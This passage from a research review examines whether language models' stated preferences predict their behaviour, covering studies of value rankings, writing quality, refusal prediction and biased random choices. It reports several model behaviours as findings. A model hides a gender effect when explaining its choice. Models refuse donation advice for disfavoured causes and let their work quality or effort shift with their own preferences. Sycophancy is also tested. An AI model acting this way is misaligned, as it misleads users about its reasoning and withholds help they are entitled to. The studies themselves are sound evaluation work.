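Another general question was whether people put looks before financial success when they choose a partner, which concerns people rather than the model's preference. In the matching scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when told it was Peter and the richer one when told it was Kate. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to prompts that cast a model as a human character. The answers do show that the character's gender affected the choice, which GPT-4.1 did not mention when asked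 to explain itself.

*Mind the Gap*, which Nottingham also co-wrote, shows how much the match between stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers a model may give. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, the models chose between two values at a time in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served different values. Each method produced a ranking of the 16 values, and the study calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

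When both tasks forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the study discarded those answers, the correlation rose for most models and reached about 0.7 for Llama, probably because forced answers about nearly equal values add noise to the stated ranking. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

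That last result is weak evidence that the models' values and choices conflict. Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, and the study excluded a model only if its neutral share was above 99%. For a model at 99%, the ranking of 16 values would rest on just 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. Ranking the values separately from two halves of the dilemmas would reveal the noise from so small a sample, whereas repeating the study's greedy runs would not.

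### Whether preferences affect a model's work

Models' stated preferences closely predict their donation advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed models to choose between pairs drawn from a set of 72 entities, and in separate conversations asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preference and advice was 0.94 to 0.98, which is unsurprising because the two questions are very similar. The models also refused to give donation advice more often when they ranked the entities low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

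The link was much weaker when the models had to complete tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

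In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a larger test with writing tasks. They used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit seven models' utilities for political policies and for saving people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted at least 89% of held-out choices in every case.

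Each model then entered a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The model wrote two texts for the same assignment, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. The assignments were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes. In further comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

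| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-utility texts had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort worked in 25. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility texts were ties. The models did no better on essays when they could reason first. The utilities came from answers at temperature 0, while the texts were sampled at temperature 1. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because rankings usually change little with temperature.

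The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. It does not show that a reward could have had the same effect, because a model that responds to an appeal is following an instruction. The harmful outcomes do show that a stated consequence can affect a model's work, because the texts got worse without any instruction to write badly.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured do not act as incentives. Their results support this for the outcomes they compared, but most comparisons were between a good outcome and a better one. Apart from the policies, even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved a person or an animal, and a model that ranks an outcome low would not necessarily rather prevent it. The policies are a better test because the lowest-ranked ones included a national ban on abortion. Larger utility gaps did not significantly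 increase the share of wins for policies either.

### Predicted and actual refusals

An evaluator can directly compare what a model says with what it does by asking whether it will refuse a request and then sending it the request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did this with 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests had five harm levels, from clearly safe (level 1) through borderline (level 3) and likely harmful (level 4) to clearly harmful (level 5).

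Each request had three wordings. For each wording, the model predicted whether it would refuse, stated its confidence from 1 to 5 and rated the harm. It then received the same wording in a new conversation. A classifier labelled the answers, and Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. The table also shows accuracy for requests near the boundary, which the model refused 20% to 40% of the time ("leaning safe") or 60% to 80% of the time ("leaning harmful").

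| Model | Correct predictions | Leaning safe | Leaning harmful | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Here d' and c describe the model's predictions rather than its refusals, so a negative c means it predicted refusal too readily. Llama's main problem was predicting too many refusals. It predicted correctly for only 68.7% of the requests it almost always answered. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 31%, but the reported d' and c imply 22%, so the reported d' is probably somewhat too high.

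Confidence reliably indicated accuracy for only some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right 76.3% of the time at the same confidence, which was below its overall accuracy. Accuracy also varied by topic. On hate speech, the two Claude models were right at least 98.9% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was right 82.2% of the time.

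Accuracy falls near the boundary partly because a prediction that ignores wording can't fully match behavior that depends on it. If a model refuses one of three wordings, a prediction that stays the same for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored close to this limit. The Claude models scored 75% or more, which suggests that their predictions accounted for some of the effect of wording.

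Gondil reports that the refusal rate jumped from 0.3% at level 3 to 57% at level 4. These figures fit Claude Sonnet 4 but cannot hold for every model. GPT-5.2's reported errors imply about 360 refusals, but it gave only 300 answers at levels 4 and 5 combined, so it must have refused at least 60 milder requests.

The jump also makes refusals easier to predict without self-knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 wrong predictions out of 900, and in 60 of them it expected to refuse but answered. A simple rule that predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance below them would have made about 65 errors, if the two refusal rates are Claude Sonnet 4's and the model refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2. The model may therefore have based its predictions on how harmful each request looked, as any reader could, without special knowledge of its own behaviour. An evaluator could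 test for such knowledge by having a different model predict the same refusals.

Gondil also found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. The design almost guarantees this finding, because with three answers per request the observed rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. One refusal in three answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. A request that the model refuses half the time will get three matching answers in 25% of cases and so look clear-cut.

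A weaker version of the claim holds for three of the models. Of the 300 requests, GPT-5.2 gave mixed answers to 75, the Claude models to between 32 and 38 each, and Llama to 18. A request that a model refuses half the time gives mixed answers 75% of the time, so there could be at most about 100 such requests for GPT-5.2, about 50 for each Claude model and 24 for Llama. The true numbers are probably lower, because requests that are refused more or less than half the time can also give mixed answers. Sending each request 20 times would narrow the range.

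The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. The prediction prompt did not say whether such an answer counts as a refusal, so some wrong predictions may reflect a different definition rather than a mistake about what the model would do.

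### Two readings of a gap

When stated preferences fail to predict behaviour, the model may not have a real preference. It may answer preference questions consistently even though nothing behind those answers affects what it does elsewhere. Alternatively, the question and the task may measure different things, because the task brings in considerations that the question left out. Slama and colleagues suggest versions of both explanations. The preferences may be shallow associations from training data, or training to be helpful may outweigh them whenever a user needs good work.

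If helpfulness hides a preference, the preference should reappear when both options are equally helpful. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case. The researchers had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, 20 times each. In new conversations, they asked the models to settle a group's plans by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 still favoured the activities it had rated highly. Over 10,000 pairings, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

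Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought best for the group, but Betley and colleagues found that the models' stated preferences usually explained the picks better than did their ratings of what would benefit the user. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is evidence against the idea that preferences never affect effort.

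There is also evidence that asking a model about its preferences and observing its choices in a task can measure different things. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games. The predictions were wrong, most consistently about how much money the model itself would earn. Planning ahead cannot explain the mismatch, because it no longer matters in the last round, but something else about the games might.

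Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared how well answers to specific and broad questions matched the behaviour of 11 models. Answers about the exact behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a gambling game, had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions) and honesty. Answers about broad personality traits had almost no correlation with behaviour. In these tests, the models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. When the two were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for most models, with the sharpest drop for sycophancy.

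For sycophancy, Kocielnik and colleagues found that the behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to another, so no stated preference could have predicted it. An investigator can check for this by measuring behaviour in two separate tasks as well as asking the model about it. If the model behaves consistently across the tasks but not as it said it would, the stated preference is the doubtful measure. If its behaviour differs between the tasks even after correction for noise, the model has no single preference across them that it could state.
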